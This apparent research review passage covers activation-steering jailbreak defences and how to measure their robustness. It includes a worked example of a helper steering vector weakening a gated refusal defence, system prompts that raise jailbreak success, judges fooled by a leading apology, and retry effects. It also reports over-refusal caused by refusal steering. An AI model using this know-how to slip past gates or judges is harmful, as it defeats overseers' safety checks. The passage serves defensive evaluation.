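A refusal defence and a compliance vector can be the same direction with opposite signs. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, steering along the refusal direction without a gate caused heavy over-refusal. Partly for this reason, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering's side effects, left out steering towards refusal.

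The same steering method can make a model harder or easier to jailbreak, depending on what it is used for. Sheng and colleagues used Surgical as a jailbreak defence, and it helped Llama-3.1-8B withstand more attacks. The fifth method in Goyal and Daumé III's test is the one behind Surgical, but there it was used to reduce over-refusal, and it lowered the same model's safety under jailbreaks from 55 to 30.

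No one seems to have published a test of a refusal defence running alongside a separate steering vector for helpfulness or formatting. AdaSteer comes close because part of it steers the model away from refusal, which let more attacks through on Gemma.

With two constant vectors, the pushes simply add up, and a compliance vector could cancel much of the defence. With a gated defence, the order matters. Suppose the toy version of AlphaSteer, which adds twice the second number of the activation, protects a model that also uses the JSON vector (2, −0.5). A disguised harmful request starts at (1, 1.2):

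- Without the JSON vector, the defence adds 2.4 to the second number, which reaches 3.6, and the model refuses.
- If the operator adds the JSON vector after the gate has read the activation, the second number reaches 3.1, and the model still refuses.
- If the operator adds it before, the gate reads (3, 0.7) and adds only 1.4. The second number reaches 2.1, and the model answers.

In the last case, the JSON vector lowers the activation and also weakens the defence's response. It could switch CAST off, because increasing the first number lowers the cosine similarity, as innocuous padding does. A vector that raised the gate's score would instead make the model refuse more harmless requests. Operators can reduce both risks by fitting the gate while the other vector is active, then running the jailbreak and over-refusal tests on the combined system.

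*Steering Externalities* also describes a single vector meant to encourage both helpful answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones. It was built from 50 prompts of each kind, paired with those responses. On Llama-3-8B, plain harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time with this mixed vector, compared with 36% with the compliance vector and 4% without steering. Under CoP, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73% respectively. The mixed vector therefore avoided most of the compliance vector's increase in attack success, but it gave no more protection than leaving the model unsteered. It also showed little benefit, since refusals of harmless prompts fell only from 2% to 1%.

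## How should a claim of robustness be read?

A claim that a defence stops 95% of jailbreaks should be read as a result for one defence on one model, tested with one attack, one set of requests and one judge. Changing any of these can move the figure by tens of percentage points. The model is usually small and open, and the number of attempts is limited, so the figure can greatly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

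### A success rate belongs to a whole set-up

The 2026 version of *SoK*, the survey of prompt security by Hong, Wu and colleagues, writes every result as a tuple

$$\langle M, A, D, S, J \rangle$$

for the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, each with its settings. The researchers tested 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences on 100 harmful requests, and scored the responses with three judges. None of the nine defences steers activations, but tests of steering face the same measurement problems.

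The choice of model matters because a small model may fail to follow a rewritten request, as the survey's comparison of hosted and open models showed. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests, but to only 24.8% on average when 16 black-box attacks rewrote them. A low success rate under attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness without the rate for plain requests.

A robustness result also depends on the attack's settings. ABJAttack uses a helper model to turn the request into a description of a character. Against Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 27% of requests when Qwen3-8B was also the helper, and on 61% when Vicuna-13B was. An attacker who tried all four tested helpers would have succeeded on 88%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern for PAIR, whose best single configuration fails on some requests that other configurations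 succeed on.

A defence can also make attacks more successful. RPO, which adds a tuned safety text to the prompt, raised the average attack success rate on five open models from 37.9% to 41.2%. It turned a safe response into a harmful one in 17.7% of cases and did the reverse slightly less often. Some of those changes could reflect luck in the attacks that search for a prompt, but RPO also made 19.5% of responses to plain requests newly harmful, and those requests involve no search. A test on GPTFuzz alone would have made RPO look like a strong defence, because it cut that attack's success rate by 36.2 points, but it raised the rates of four other attacks, including GCG and ReNeLLM, by 14.6 to 25.5 points.

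A defence's name may not describe what its code does. By default, the survey's output filter returned a refusal in place of any response that contained none of its listed refusal phrases, whatever the subject. It cut attack success on hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 points.

The sample of requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large jailbreak study. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A defence that refuses such requests gets credit for over-refusal.

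### How much of the result comes from the judge?

Hong and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier judge the same saved ABJAttack responses twice. It marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful, depending on the helper model, when given the full attack prompt as the description of the harmful behaviour, and 3% to 18% when given the original request instead. A different judge, given only the responses, marked 27% to 61% as harmful. The researchers had no human labels, so they couldn't establish which figure was closest to the truth.

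Whether a defence appears to work can even depend on the choice of judge. RPO made attacks 3.2 points more successful when scored by the survey's main judge, made no clear difference when scored by the HarmBench classifier, and made them 2.0 points less successful when scored by refusal phrases.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors affect a comparison. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful responses, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

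$$\text{ASR} = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

In their example, two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, $t$ = 0.76 and $f$ = 0.16 on the first system, and $t$ = 0.90 and $f$ = 0.30 on the second. Equal accuracy doesn't make the measured rates comparable, because missed harm lowers the measured rate and false alarms raise it.

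Automated judges can have high error rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared them with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of its flags were wrong. Three general language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. If a judge caught 6% of harmful responses and raised no false alarms, a defence that let half of all attacks through would have a measured attack success rate of 3%.

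In one of Gao's tests, adding a single refusal sentence to the start of a harmful response, without changing the rest, made the language-model judges reverse their verdict 39% to 88% of the time. Steering towards refusal could plausibly produce the same kind of response, an apology followed by harmful content, which these judges would often count as a successful defence.

A judge that does well on ordinary responses may also do badly on the outputs of attacked models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges performed close to chance against human labels when the attacks and target models changed. Researchers therefore need to measure $t$ and $f$ on responses from the steered model itself. They can then estimate the true rate as

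$$p = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

although this estimate becomes unstable when $t$ and $f$ are close.

### The same model under a different system prompt

Park and colleagues use the term "operational state" for the conditions that earlier text creates before a harmful request arrives. The personality prompts that greatly changed how often replayed jailbreaks succeeded are examples. They tested seven models in the default state and with five personalities. Harmful requests without a jailbreak failed in every state, so an ordinary safety check would have found no difference between the states.

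Everyday job descriptions in the system prompt also had large effects. On Llama-2-13B, jailbreaks from the probability-guided search succeeded 14% of the time with the default prompt, 64% when the prompt made the model a philosophy tutor, and 4% when it made the model a performance engineer. On Llama-2-7B, making the model a creative writing coach raised the rate from 2% to 86%.

To summarise how much a model varies, they propose an index based on the standard deviation of the success rate across states:

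$$\text{SSI} = 1 - 2\,\text{Std}_s(\text{ASR}_s)$$

For Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 2% in the default state and 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44% in the five personality states. The six rates have a mean of 24% and a standard deviation of 20 points, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60. A model with the same rate in every state would score 1, even if that rate were 100%, so the index is only useful alongside the success rate.

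The study's headline count is weaker evidence than these shifts because chance alone could produce a similar count. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. If all six states differed only by chance, the default would be highest about one time in six, so roughly 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations would still show an increase. The large shifts also depend on which requests are tested. On two other collections of requests, where the researchers judged responses by checking for refusal phrases, Llama-2-7B's rate was 0% in every state.

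Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also increased the success rate of the same search-based jailbreaks from 2% to 20% on Llama-2-7B with the default system prompt.

Park and colleagues link the shifts to activations. They trained a probe on Llama-2-13B to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones, and the average probe score in each state had a correlation of 0.94 with that state's success rate. For job descriptions that the probe had not been trained on, the correlation was 0.61. This is only an association, but it suggests a risk for steering. If a system prompt moves activations along a refusal-related direction, a gate threshold or steering strength fitted under the default prompt may be wrong under the operator's own prompt. Park and colleagues tested no steering defence, so an operator would have to check this.

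### Zero successes isn't a zero success rate

Suppose an attack fails in all 40 attempts against a defended model. The true success rate could still be well above zero. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, which contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate $\hat{p}$:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With no successes, $\hat{p} = 0$. Squaring both sides and dividing by $p$ gives $p \le z^2(1-p)/n$, and therefore

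$$p \le \frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{40 + 3.84} \approx 8.8\%$$

An attack that fails in all 40 attempts could still work about one time in eleven. With 100 failures and no successes, the upper limit on its success rate is 3.7%, and getting that limit below 1% takes at least 381 failures.

Small differences between defences need the same care. If one defence stops 92 of 100 attacks and another stops 97, their intervals overlap, running from 85% to 96% and from 92% to 99%. When both defences face the same requests, comparing results request by request can give a more precise estimate of the difference. Hong and colleagues do this by repeatedly drawing 100 requests at random from their sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time. Because each estimate covered many models and attacks, they could detect that one defence lowered attack success by only 1.3 percentage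 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.2).

The Wilson interval assumes independent attempts. Forty rewordings of four requests carry less information than forty different requests, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next. Sheng and colleagues' 700 jailbreak prompts per model, for example, came from 100 questions. The interval also covers only chance variation within the same test, not judge errors, new kinds of attack or more persistent attackers.

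### What retrying does to a low success rate

At the 8.8% limit above, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Like the earlier examples of retrying, this uses the formula for independent attempts:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

This formula can be very misleading when $p$ is an average over requests, because attacks succeed much more often on some requests than on others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of single attempts. Every request might have a 2% chance of success, or 4% of requests might succeed half the time and the rest never. The table shows the share of requests that get a harmful answer in these two cases and an intermediate one.

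| How the 2% is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all requests | 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| Unevenly, with many requests near zero | 2% | 13% | 39% | 61% |
| Only on 4% of requests | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases, even though the defence is nearly useless in the first and holds up well in the last.

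The middle row uses the model in Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that success probabilities vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. (The table uses $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 9.8.) For large $N$, the share of requests that get a harmful answer is then approximately

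$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - C N^{-a}$$

where the constant $C$ depends on $a$ and $b$. A smaller $a$ means that more requests have a success probability near zero, so extra attempts help less. With 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues could predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline.

The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that random small changes to the prompt did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a method called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but better by the fifteenth. A defence that performs best against single attempts may likewise not be best against repeated ones. These calculations leave out what an attacker learns from earlier attempts.

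Even a single comparison can mix different ways of counting attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study judged its own method on the response selected as best from 392, but judged GCG on a single response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as successful only if every attempt succeeds. If an attack has a 30% chance of success per attempt, its success rate over five independent attempts is 83% when one success is enough and 0.2% when all five must succeed. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, but would greatly understate the risk from someone who needs only one answer.

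Evaluations should try plain requests as many times as they try jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B the 160 requests described above without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, though with a different judge.

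### From test models to deployed systems

Most of the steering results come from open models with seven to nine billion parameters, tested without the filters, account monitoring and long system prompts that can come with a commercial model. It isn't clear whether this makes the defences look stronger or weaker than they are. A larger model may recognise harm better, but it can also follow ciphers and elaborate scenarios that a small model can't.

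The survey allows only a limited comparison between hosted and open models. Its six hosted models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave harmful answers to 10.3% of plain requests, compared with 36.0% for its five open models. Black-box attacks produced newly harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups, 20.4% for hosted models and 21.2% for open ones. The averages also hid weak points. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but GPTFuzz succeeded 41.8% of the time.

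Google's use of probes in Gemini is evidence that a defence can read activations in a commercial product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google has deployed. Such a probe resembles the gate of a steering defence, but it doesn't change the model's activations. If its score passes a threshold, the system can take some other protective step. The paper therefore doesn't show that Google, or any other developer, deploys refusal steering.

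The table compares the selected probe with a simpler one that averages a linear score over all tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Test | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
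| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe worked on short attacks but failed almost completely when the same kind of request was inside a very long prompt, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. The selected probe avoids this by taking the highest score over short windows of text. Steering gates that use a single token don't average over the prompt, but the papers that introduced them mostly used short prompts, so their behaviour on very long ones is largely unknown.

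The selected probe's weakest result, 42.5%, was on the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive red teaming, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in one go, without feedback from the probe, so the figure is closer to a result from a static test. They also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Deployment also changes where the threshold is set. In one case, false alarms on ordinary requests were given ten times the weight of missed attacks. An operator of a steered model would probably have to make a similar choice, which could let through attacks that a more sensitive gate stopped in a published test.

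### What a sound test reports

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both give recommendations for reporting jailbreak tests. Applied to a steering defence, with the problems above in mind, they suggest that a report should include:

- the exact model version, system prompt, chat template and decoding settings, and whether callers can prefill the answer
- the steered layers and tokens, the length and strength of the vector, the gate's threshold, and the kinds of attack in the data used to fit them
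- the attack's code version, helper models and feedback, what the attacker knew about the defence, and whether the search ran on the defended model
- success after 1, 10, 100 or more attempts per request, with the stopping rule, alongside plain requests that got the same number of attempts
- the list of requests and how the researchers chose them, with raw counts and intervals that treat attempts on the same request as related
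- the judge's instructions, the text it saw and its threshold, with its error rates on hand-labelled responses from both the defended and the undefended model, separately for each attack
- ordinary ability and over-refusal at the same steering strength, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in structure, as in OR-Bench, as well as the alarming words in XSTest
- the saved responses and evaluation code, so that others can find errors like those that led Mitra to withdraw the prefilling results
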